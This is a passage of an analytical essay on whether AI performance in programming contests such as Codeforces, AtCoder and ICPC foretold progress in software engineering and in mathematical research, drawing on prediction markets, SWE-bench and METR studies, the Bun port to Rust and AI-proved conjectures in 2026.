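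o3 changed the mood. robinyqc, whose rating had once been higher than any model's, wrote in December 2024 that being overtaken had always seemed inevitable, but not within "just about a year". A commenter predicted that a model would match a legendary grandmaster, the title Codeforces gives at 3000, within two years. Gemini 3 Deep Think did so in under 14 months, if Google's estimate is accepted.

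Others didn't believe o3's rating. In a thread started by Qingyu, one contestant said they would accept the rating only after o3 was tested in a live contest, and the comment received 55 net upvotes. Another asked how o3 could reach 2700 if it was so slow that it might spend the whole round on the first problem. Someone replied that OpenAI must be running many attempts in parallel. Several people who had paid for o1 said it failed problems far below its advertised level.

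One commenter said that somebody had already tried o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1, in a live round, and that it had solved problems E and F. Another added that it had failed the much easier problem B after several attempts. This fits the uneven results in OpenAI's tests of o3 and explains why a customer could find a model useless on a problem that a person with the same rating would solve in minutes.

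In February 2025, a Codeforces user asked when AI would surpass the best contestants of the time, such as Korotkevich. Answers that gave a date included 8 August 2025, January 2026, "next year" and about 2045. The person who chose 2045 cited diminishing returns, arguing that becoming the best in the world was probably a thousand times harder than rising from the lowest grade to Candidate Master.

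The commenter was right that progress would slow near the top, but the predicted date was too late. Early progress had been so fast that even a sixfold slowdown left a wait of only a year or two. The commenter gave no reason why the extra difficulty should mean a 20-year wait, and AI developers were quickly increasing their training efforts.

### Markets on the top rating

Traders on Manifold put numbers on the same hopes. Most of the markets had very few traders, especially at the start.

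| Market | Time of price | Traders | Price | Outcome under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI rating above 3985 by the end of 2025 | Early January 2025 | 3 | 69% | No |
| Same market | Late January 2025 | 6 | 42% | No |
| Same market | July 2025 | 25 | 25% | No |
| Top AI rating of 4000 or more at the end of 2025 | Early April 2025 | 28 | 66% | No |
| Same market | 12 April 2025 | 28 | 72% | No |
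| AI first on Codeforces by the end of 2025 | Last price | 47 | 4% | No |
| AI beats humans at the AtCoder final of July 2025 | July 2025 | – | 25% | No, it came second |

Manifold's *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces* required a laboratory to announce and verify a rating above 3985 by 31 December 2025. No known announcement met that condition. The early probability of 69% has a poor Brier score of 0.48, but it is weak evidence of what people expected. Three traders had exchanged 72 units of play money, so one person could easily have set that probability.

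By the end of January, Manifold had six traders on the question, and the price had fallen 27 points over another 112 units of trading. In April it was back at 68%. Altman and Weil had made their predictions in between, which may have caused the rise, although the market's record doesn't prove it. By July, halfway through the year, Manifold had 25 traders and the price had dropped to 25%, for a respectable Brier score of 0.06.

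Manifold's *Top score on codeforces by an AI model* market divided the possible ratings into brackets and accepted any reliable announcement, even for an unreleased model. In early April, traders gave 66% to 4000 or more and only 7% to the bracket from 3250 to 3500. Google's rating of 3455, announced six weeks after the deadline, would have fallen in the 7% bracket. Traders were too optimistic about the most likely result, and they also left too little probability for a model that improved by several hundred points but stopped short of the top bracket.

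A week later, the probability of a rating of 4000 or more was 72% on Manifold, with no new traders and about 300 more units of trading. The probability of a rating above 3985 was still 68% on the other market. It should have been at least as high as the first, since any rating of 4000 or more is also above 3985. The second market's stricter verification requirement might explain the difference, but it seems more likely that nobody had corrected it.

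The market with the most traders was on whether AI would be the top competitive coder on Codeforces by the end of 2025. Accrue's *Mr Beastly*, which lists one Manifold user's markets, shows it as resolved, with 47 traders and a last price of 4%. Like the 0.8% for a Codeforces win in 2024, this is a final price, so it doesn't show whether these traders forecast more accurately in the spring than those in the other two markets.

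The AtCoder market was different because it concerned a scheduled contest, so traders didn't have to wait for a laboratory to publish a result. The Decoder described the match as close, so it was defensible for traders to give the AI a 25% chance, and 40% would have been defensible too.

### Why no model took the top rating

By the end of 2025, AI had outscored every university team at the ICPC World Finals and won an open AtCoder heuristic contest. Someone who had predicted that AI would "beat humans at competitive programming" in 2025 could cite either result as evidence. The markets on whether AI would reach the highest rating still resolved NO, partly because AI wasn't yet good enough and partly because their criteria were hard to meet.

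A rating near 4000 requires an entrant to beat the best people repeatedly. Suppose a model entered a round against only the ten users on the leaderboard above. Quan and colleagues' formula would give it a rating of about 3950 for first place and about 3800 for second. Including the weaker entrants would raise both figures somewhat, but the model's rating for that round would still be roughly 150 points lower if it came second. A model could also win every round and have a rating below 3985 if few of the top contestants took part.

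Meanwhile, the highest human rating fell. Benq led the leaderboard with 3792, almost 200 points below the figure in the Manifold market, and Korotkevich was eighth with 3428. An AI could therefore have had the highest rating on Codeforces without reaching 3985. Gemini 3 Deep Think's estimated rating was already slightly above Korotkevich's, but 337 points below Benq's. At the end of 2024, an AI would have needed almost the same rating to pass Korotkevich, rank first on Codeforces or exceed 3985, but these later required different ratings.

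AI developers also had little reason to publish a rating. OpenAI could announce that it had solved every problem at the World Finals, a result that is easier to understand than a simulated rating and doesn't depend on assumptions about typing speed. Even Google's rating of 3455 may have understated what its model could do. dhuamanilu (2026) pointed out that Google had tested the model with "no tools", so it couldn't run its programs before submitting them, as human contestants routinely do.

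Codeforces did not allow developers to settle the question with a real account. The rule Mirzayanov announced in September 2024 covers registered contestants and people who enter a rated round out of competition. They may use AI to translate a problem statement or complete minor pieces of code, but not to find an algorithm or fix a rejected program. OpenAI would have needed an exception to enter unrated, as suggested in Qingyu's thread. AtCoder also applies its restrictions to unrated participants in its regular algorithm contests, but has separate rules for heuristic contests.

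The restrictions make sense because, as di_z argued, a cheat in a Codeforces round pushes down everyone below them, while a cheat in an online game of Go harms one opponent. Adults also have few in-person contests that could show who is really good. Mirzayanov admitted that the site could not enforce its rules strictly, and compared the problem to a contestant secretly getting ideas from a large team.

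Somebody could secretly run a strong model from an ordinary account and earn a rating, but a forecasting question could hardly rely on accounts that hide their use of AI and disappear when caught. In *Goodbye 2025*, ink65536 (2026) reported rising from 3141st place to 3017th after the last round of 2025, when Codeforces removed 124 higher-placed entrants, just under 4% of those who had been ahead. ink65536 blamed AI for all of them, though some may have cheated in other ways.

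Manifold's question about when AIs would be good at complex problems resolves to the percentage of people rated below the best automated agent on Codeforces. In June 2025, its creator added that a year with no eligible agent would resolve to 0%. Since o3's estimated rating was at the 99.8th percentile, almost any strong agent that qualified would have brought the answer close to 100%. The market's 11 traders still put 2025 at 45%, probably because they were forecasting whether an agent would be allowed on the site and stay within the $80 budget, much more than how well AI could program.

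Measurement problems don't fully excuse the forecasts. If Borys Minaiev was right about how far OpenAI's models still had to go in January 2026, an official Codeforces account would probably not have reached first place by December 2025 either, and better access would only have made that clearer.

### Insiders, traders and contestants compared

OpenAI's July 2026 win over the AtCoder finalists, reported by The Decoder, is the fairest event for judging the forecast dates, because Altman, Weil and the contestants were all comparing AI with the best humans. By that measure, Altman and Weil were at most about seven months early. Among the contestants' guesses, August 2025 was 11 months early, January 2026 was six months early, "next year" was right, and 2045 was about 19 years late.

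The best and worst single answers therefore both came from contestants. The median of the four dated guesses falls in 2026, which is less impressive given that there were only four and some may have been jokes. Together, the contestants' guesses gave a reader in February 2025 no good way to choose between that summer and the middle of the century. Altman's answer was narrower and more useful, though his "maybe" could mean a probability of 20% or 60%.

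Only the traders' forecasts can be scored properly. Their April prices were bad and their July price was fairly good, but by July they had a shorter period to forecast. Altman and Weil may have influenced the April prices, in which case the insiders' and traders' mistakes should count as one.

Ranking the forecasters would require many more independent questions. The three Codeforces markets were about nearly the same event, and Altman and Weil presumably relied on the same internal results. The event did not happen, so someone who gave it a 40% chance assigned twice as much probability to the actual outcome as someone who gave it 70%. That is only one bit of evidence in favor of the first forecaster, the same amount that Yudkowsky earned over Christiano.

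A wider sample suggests that short-term predictions about 2025 tended to be too optimistic. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor graded 12 forecasts about that year, and nine expected more than happened. One of the nine gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems with a million-dollar reward. Taylor warns that people who make bold predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive progress, so the sample can't show that informed people in general were too optimistic.

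Taylor also quotes Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who said in 2025 that world-class AI programmers would probably appear "within the next one or two years". He was right, largely because he allowed a wider window. Altman and Weil understood the direction and rough speed of progress better than most contestants had in 2022, but their deadline, the end of a calendar year, was a few months too early.

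## Did contest success predict skill at software engineering?

Many people who forecast contest results cared about them mainly as a clue to ordinary software work. After the ICPC World Finals of September 2025, VentureBeat (2025) suggested that the models' problem-solving might soon benefit businesses. That hope depends on one of two claims. The ranking claim is that, at any given time, models that do better at contests are also better at software engineering. The timing claim is that AI passes engineering milestones a predictable time after contest milestones, so a contest win gives early warning. The ranking claim was barely true in early 2025. The timing claim has been somewhat more accurate, but depending on the milestones, the engineering one can come almost two years after the contest one or even before it.

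### Six models on two tests

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source projects. The AI receives a project's code and a description of a problem, edits the code, and passes if the project's tests then succeed. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), 93 professionals screened the tasks.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, and compared it with five others in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

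| Model | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 717 | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 759 | 38.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1134 | 42.0% |
| o1-mini | 1820 | 41.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2029 | 49.2% |
| o1 | 2061 | 48.9% |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest contest rating and the highest bug-fixing score. By the Elo formula, it would have beaten o1 in about one of every 2,300 rounds. Its score on SWE-bench Verified was 1.9 points higher than o1's, a difference of nine or ten tasks out of 500. That difference is within the margin of error, so the two models were about equally good at fixing bugs.

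Across all six models, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.29. The model with the higher rating also fixed more bugs in eight of the 15 possible pairs, which is barely better than chance. Without Claude, the correlation rises to 0.85 and eight of the remaining ten pairs agree. A correlation that depends this much on one model isn't reliable. Still, someone who used contest ratings to choose a model for engineering work in January 2025 would have ranked Claude last, although it fixed the most bugs.

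The comparison between DeepSeek's models is cleaner because R1 and V3 started from the same base model. R1's contest rating was 895 points higher, which put it at the 96th percentile of contestants, compared with the 59th for V3. Its bug-fixing score was 7.2 points higher, or 36 more tasks. That is a real gain, but too small to suggest such a large difference in contest skill.

Even this gain probably came partly from training on engineering examples. DeepSeek also tested R1-Zero, an experimental version trained only by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and contest programming. R1-Zero's rating was 310 points higher than V3's, but it fixed only about six more bugs out of 500. On Aider-Polyglot, another test of practical coding, R1-Zero scored 12.2%, compared with 49.6% for V3. Formatting may explain some of the gap, since the test requires edits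 in a set form and R1-Zero tended to write unreadable answers.

DeepSeek then built R1 in several stages. The contest rating rose at every stage, from 1444 to 2029, while the bug-fixing score first fell from 43.2% to 39.6% and then rose to 49.2%. Both scores rose in the later stages, but by then DeepSeek had added engineering data, so the bug-fixing gains can't be attributed to contest practice alone.

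The figures have two weaknesses. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, and OpenAI may have used a different procedure for letting the model edit code. The ratings also come from only ten Division 2 contests. Neither weakness could explain a gap of 1,344 rating points between two models that fix the same number of bugs.

### The same argument about people

Programmers had already argued for years over whether contest winners make good colleagues. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, said in a talk that winning programming contests was "actually a negative factor for performing well on the job" (quoted in *Berksons paradox*, 2015). He was describing a machine learning model that a Google team had built in the mid-2000s to find which features of employees predicted good performance. He suggested that contest winners are used to finding a solution fast and moving on. According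 to *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017), people rediscovered the video of the talk a couple of times a year and drew all kinds of conclusions from it.

Selection could produce such a result even if contest skill did no harm. *Berksons paradox* gives the example of a hypothetical university that scores applicants from 0 to 100 on contest skill and on job skill, and admits those whose two scores add up to at least 150. If the scores are independent and every value is equally likely, the university admits one applicant in eight, and the correlation between the two scores among those admitted is −0.5. An applicant with a contest score of 60 needs a job score of at least 90 to get in, while one with a contest score of 100 needs only 50.

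Erik Bernhardsson used simulated job applicants to argue that hiring could produce the negative correlation in *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015). He assumed that contest skill and real ability have a slight positive correlation. If a company hires perfectly, the correlation among its employees remains positive, at almost 0.2. If it gives contests too much weight in interviews, the correlation turns negative. The right response would be to give contests less weight, but still some.

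Norvig later corrected the claim, attributing the correlation to chance rather than selection. He wrote that it had appeared in a small initial data set and vanished when Google gathered more data. Among many rare traits, he explained, a few will seem to predict performance by chance, and people can always make up a story about why. The Google result is therefore not evidence that contest skill makes engineers better or worse.

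DeepSeek's table covers only six models. It was also meant to compare R1 with strong rivals, so DeepSeek had little reason to include a model that was bad at both contests and engineering. The correlation would have been much higher if the table had included a few older models that failed at almost everything. The ranking claim can therefore be true of language models in general but useless for choosing among the best ones, which is what most people want to do.

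### Later models

The difference between contests and engineering is easier to see with GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a software task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt each task, runs each model on it six times, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success, not how long the model itself works.

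GPT-5's time horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A month later, at the ICPC World Finals, GPT-5 solved 11 problems, as many as the best human team, which spent about 80 person-minutes per problem.

The times are roughly similar, but they come from people with different levels of skill. METR's professionals have about five years of experience on average, and most of them would presumably fail a World Finals problem however long they worked on it. So GPT-5 did better on the problems that are much harder for people. It had some help in the contest, because a second model chose which of its solutions to submit, but that advantage seems too small to explain the whole difference.

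By 2026, contest scores could barely distinguish the best models. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both got full marks on Vals AI's olympiad problems, so those scores can't show which is the better engineer. A 2026 equivalent of DeepSeek's table has to combine separate tests, and scores on the engineering tests still differ widely. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% and 69.2%.

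*Vibe Coding* treats the drop from one benchmark to the other as a sign that models had seen the older problems. That surely explains some of the drop, but the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are also harder, so the drop alone can't show how much. All four scores come from Anthropic. When the company Scale ran SWE-Bench Pro independently, models of the same class reached only about 60%, though Scale had not yet tested the newest ones. In February 2026, after auditing 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and said it no longer measured the best models' coding ability.

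A model's score on one engineering test doesn't closely predict its score on another either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists three models that score 80.1%, 88.2% and 88.3% on Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks at a computer's command line. The same three score 31.8%, 61.0% and 68.0% on questions about how a large codebase works. A contest score was therefore unlikely to predict results on every engineering test.

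### What a contest leaves out

Contest problems are short and fully specified, and the judge gives a verdict within minutes. A software engineer working in a large codebase often has to meet unwritten requirements, and someone will have to maintain the code for years.

METR chose self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so its tasks are closer to contests than to most jobs. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, not to what someone who already knows the project could do. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

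Like programming contests, SWE-bench Verified tests whether code works but doesn't assess its quality, such as how readable it is. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that when METR showed project maintainers code changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, the maintainers rejected about half for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions.

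Fast checking also matters for training. DeepSeek attributed R1's modest engineering gains to the time it takes to test software, which had led the company to do little reinforcement learning on it. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. If checking each attempt took one second, a single machine would need about two months to check them all. If each check meant running a project's tests for five minutes, it would need about 50 years. Spreading those tests over 1,000 machines would cut the time to 18 days, still more than twice as long as R1-Zero's whole training run.

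If this explanation is right, AI should improve soon at engineering that a computer can check, because developers can buy more machines and write faster tests. It should improve more slowly at the parts that need a person's judgement. The explanation that contests are artificial doesn't predict this difference.

### Did AI make engineers faster?

The best-known evidence against AI's usefulness to engineers comes from a trial METR ran between February and June 2025, while o3 was scoring at gold level on olympiad problems. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 tasks from mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

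The developers in the trial mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the trial doesn't show that medal-winning AI couldn't help a working programmer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the weakest contest results in DeepSeek's table but was the best at fixing bugs. The trial does undermine SWE-bench Verified as a measure of how much a model helps programmers, since a model that could fix half of the benchmark's bugs on its own apparently slowed down the people who used it.

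METR began a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks with AI took the returning developers 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and METR had cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The study therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity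 experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

AI probably went from slowing down experienced developers to speeding them up during 2025, but METR's data don't show when this happened or how large the change was. Later models helped more. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot used a single task with a numerical score, so it resembled a heuristic contest more than ordinary software work.

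Faster coding doesn't always lead to more finished software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but output rose less, because colleagues had to review all the new code. With AI agents, reviewers took longer, left more comments and sent more changes back for revision. Contests have no equivalent of code review, so no one could have predicted this problem from contest results.

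### Longer tasks

METR's time horizons rose quickly over the same period. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The second estimate is very uncertain (5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

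These dates were no easier to forecast than contest dates. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* seeing reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, especially on easily checked programming. Such progress could have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached little more than two. Six months later, Opus 4.6 had probably passed eight. In January 2026, Cotra made the opposite error, forecasting a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40. The result, roughly a 40-hour work week, was near the top of that range, although METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

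Extending the trend in a straight line is also risky. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### A million lines of Rust

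In May 2026, Claude translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the translation covered all 535,496 lines and took 11 days. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, supervised the work and estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

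Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and at least two others, which saw only the changes, looked for errors. Early on, the copies kept undoing one another's work, so Sumner banned the commands that caused it. The whole job cost about $165,000 at public prices.

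This is evidence of engineering skill, and Sumner's users seem to have accepted the result. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released Claude Code program, which relies on Bun, and concluded that the new version of Bun was running on millions of devices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025, so he had an interest in making the result look good, but anyone can download the program and check for the file names.

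The task differed from a contest in its length, but it also had two of the features that make contests easy for AI. The old program was a complete specification of the new one, and Bun already had a test suite that makes more than a million checks and works with any programming language. Claude could therefore translate the code, run the tests, and fix whatever failed.

Sumner lists 19 known regressions that the tests missed, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, a Zig assertion always runs the code inside it. The Rust assertion that Claude used skips that code in the released program, so if the code did something necessary, the program broke for users. Nineteen is a small number for a million new lines, but each regression broke a requirement that nobody had written a test for.

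### How long was the lag?

The table shows the number of calendar months from four contest results to three engineering results. A negative number means the engineering result came first.

| Contest result | Day-long tasks (February 2026) | Bun port (May 2026) | Week-long tasks (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3's gold-level olympiad score, February 2025 | 12 | 15 | 21 |
| Live IOI gold, August 2025 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
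| All 12 ICPC problems, September 2025 | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| Win over the AtCoder finalists, July 2026 | −5 | −2 | 4 |

The lag ranges from minus five months to 21 months, so any single figure mostly reflects the choice of which events to compare. The last row is the strongest evidence against the timing claim. Claude translated Bun two months before an AI beat the best human contestants, so a forecaster who was waiting for that win as a warning would have received it too late.

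The fairest comparison is probably between the live olympiad gold and the first two engineering results, because all three were public demonstrations that AI could do something only skilled people had done before. That gives a lag of six to nine months for large tasks with good tests, though one sequence of events can't show that the lag is predictable. For work that depends on unstated requirements, AI has not reached a comparable milestone, and the lag is still growing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises METR's November results similarly, saying that gains continue where a computer can check the answer but models remain weaker where the work calls for judgement.

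### Why contests were still a useful clue

Contest results are relevant to engineering despite the weak correlation in DeepSeek's table. DeepSeek wrote in January 2025 that its next version would do better at engineering, because it had so far used very little reinforcement learning on such tasks. The best SWE-bench Verified score in its table was 50.8%. The best score was 80.9% at the end of the year, and Fable 5 later reached 95.0%. Contamination has probably inflated Fable 5's score, but it can't explain the Bun port or the longer time horizons.

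Reinforcement learning seems to have driven much of this progress, as it did in contests. A forecaster could have correctly predicted from o3's results in early 2025 that a method that worked this well with contest judges would also work with software tests, once developers had enough tests and could run them fast enough. This forecast uses contest results as evidence about the training method, so it doesn't require contest skill itself to carry over to engineering.

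Some skill may still carry over. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Willison that it had not trained any model specifically for the 2025 ICPC finals. The same general-purpose GPT-5 was available to programmers for everyday work. Training that makes such a model better at planning, testing and correcting itself probably helps with both contests and everyday work. The benefit may be small, though, since R1-Zero's gain of 310 rating points came with only six more fixed bugs.

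Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a reason to doubt that models must do well in contests before they can do well in software engineering. It fixed bugs as well as any model in DeepSeek's table but did poorly in contests, so AI developers can evidently improve engineering skill directly. Anyone who followed only the contest leaderboards in early 2025 would have overlooked Anthropic, whose models translated Bun a year later.

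### Entry-level programmers within five years

In April 2025, traders in one Manifold market put the probability at 92% that "entry level" AI programmers would be in industry use less than five years after a model became superhuman on a competitive programming benchmark. The five years end in September 2030 if counted from the ICPC finals, or in July 2031 if counted from the AtCoder finals.

The price looks reasonable and perhaps a little low. By May 2026 Claude was doing work that no company would give to a new graduate, though under expert supervision. The remaining doubt is mostly about what "entry level" means. Companies expect a junior programmer to turn a vague request into a sensible plan, to ask when something is unclear, and to know the codebase better after six months. METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified measure little of this, so two people could look at the same AI in 2030 and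 settle the question differently.

Even a clear "yes" would be weak evidence that contests are a good guide to software engineering skill. Five years is a long time in AI, and someone who had never heard of Codeforces but expected progress to continue would have made the same prediction.

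## Did contest success predict the automation of research?

Contest success was a good predictor of AI's progress in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where AI went from olympiad gold in 2025 to proving famous conjectures in 2026. It was a fair predictor for research that consists of running experiments to raise a measurable score. The evidence conflicts for AI research itself. Agents have failed when researchers gave them a whole project, but AI companies report that AI now does much of their research work.

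### From olympiad gold to open problems

Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, won $100 from a bet with Ernest Davis, an AI expert at New York University. Davis had bet that no AI would reach gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 4 December 2026, and AI did so in July 2025. But that September, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Aaronson wrote that AI could help a researcher who was stuck but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper".

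That limit lasted less than a year. Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* reports that in August 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved ten significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI released hundreds more solutions on 6 October. Aaronson counts 372 results, while Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math* counts 722 papers. Neither figure includes problems the models tried and failed to solve, so the success rate is unknown.

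In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that someone at a dinner the evening before asked whether a proof was still several years away. Davis's deadline for an olympiad medal, a lesser achievement, was still two weeks away.

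One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns puzzles with many variables. Each variable takes one of k values, and each rule links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If some assignment satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by trying each value for one variable and following the rules from there. But for any small ε and a large enough k, it is NP-hard to distinguish almost solvable puzzles, in which some assignment satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the rules, from puzzles in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction ε.

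The theorem means that nobody can improve much on many standard approximation methods, assuming P ≠ NP. Suppose a program has to split a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number, and guaranteeing even slightly more is now known to be NP-hard.

Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports the reactions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She said that the AI's argument invents a completely new construction, but she found it very badly written, like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics", with many references to earlier papers and little explanation of why they mattered. Lean had checked the proof, but a day after its release hardly anyone understood it. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique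 Games’ Proof* (2026), three other computer scientists had heard rumours of the AI proof and rushed to publish a milestone result of their own.

### A faster algorithm and a proof that it is the fastest

Matrix multiplication is closer to what contestants do, because part of the problem is to find a faster algorithm. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω operations, and the question is how small ω can be. The schoolbook method has ω = 3, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen reduced this factor to seven. OpenAI's October release reduced it to about 4.76, which corresponds to ω = 9/4.

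In November OpenAI proved that no algorithm can do better. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) was more surprised by the proof than by the algorithm. Many of his colleagues had been extremely confident that the answer was 2, and he had never expected a proof of anything above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Programming contestants have to find an algorithm that is fast enough, but they never have to prove that a faster one can't exist, so AI's ability extended well beyond the contest format.

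The October release also included an algorithm that computes the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, in slightly fewer than n log n steps. Contestants often use the standard n log n version to multiply polynomials. The new algorithm would probably not help them, because the saving is tiny and appears only for enormous inputs. This example shows that research and contests reward different things even when the goal in both is a fast algorithm.

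### The confident "no" of 2024

In a Codeforces discussion that silxi started in January 2024, one commenter was "pretty sure" that contest ability would not carry over to research. The commenter thought that a model would get stuck on textbook exercises without the huge number of submissions and blog posts on Codeforces.

The comment was a reasonable description of AlphaCode 2, and the commenter did limit it to "current" AI. It failed as a prediction within three years. The prediction depended on models continuing to learn only from what people had written, and reinforcement learning changed that. A new construction for a problem that specialists had worked on for two decades is hard to describe as a small variation on the training data, and so is a value of ω that most experts considered wrong.

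Anthropic and OpenAI also separately reached one of the results, that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Both released their proofs on 23 November, Anthropic first. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that both proofs show that computing a matrix's permanent takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications, but with different lower bounds, exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) for Anthropic and exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)) for OpenAI. So the ability is probably not unique to one company's system.

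This doesn't show that practice at contests caused the proofs, because the companies were improving general-purpose models the whole time, and those improvements could explain both the contest results and the proofs. Still, a forecaster who took the 2025 olympiad medals as a sign of major mathematical results within two years would have been right, and the commenter's argument would have misled them.

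People had also stated the famous problems and decided they were worth solving long before AI worked on them. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed their conjecture about quantum speed-ups in 2009. In 2019 Aaronson publicised an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong, as he recalls in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). AI supplied a correct proof in November 2026.

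In June 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao imagined large collaborations in which people would do the creative parts and AI would do most of the technical work, according to Willison (2026). Moshkovitz's description of the Unique Games proof suggests that AI can already do more than this, at least after someone has stated the problem.

### Raising a score by experiment

Heuristic contests resemble experimental research more closely than algorithm contests do. In an algorithm contest, contestants know that a solution exists because the setter already has one that passes every test. In a heuristic contest, nobody knows the best possible score. Entrants test an idea and use the result to decide what to try next. A change may raise the score on the available inputs by luck and do nothing on new ones, a problem that machine learning researchers also have with benchmarks.

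Sakana AI and AtCoder built ALE-Bench, a benchmark made from these contests, and Sakana AI developed ALE-Agent alongside it. The agent writes several programs at once, summarises the lessons from their results, and uses them to write the next batch. In the contest it won in December 2025, entrants had to plan 500 steps of machine upgrades. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AtCoder's heuristic contests, said the main difficulty was choosing which machines to invest in overall. A program that changes one step at a time tends to get stuck with its original strategy. ALE-Agent rebuilt large parts of the plan at once, and it gave machines a "virtual power" so that the search counted their value before they were running.

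According to Iwata, this was the first time ALE-Agent went beyond the range of solutions that the problem setters expected. The result is fair evidence that AI can make an unexpected discovery when someone else has defined success. Sakana AI's conclusion that AI is capable of "original scientific discovery" is too strong, because the contest supplied the question and the scoring formula, and each program took only seconds to test.

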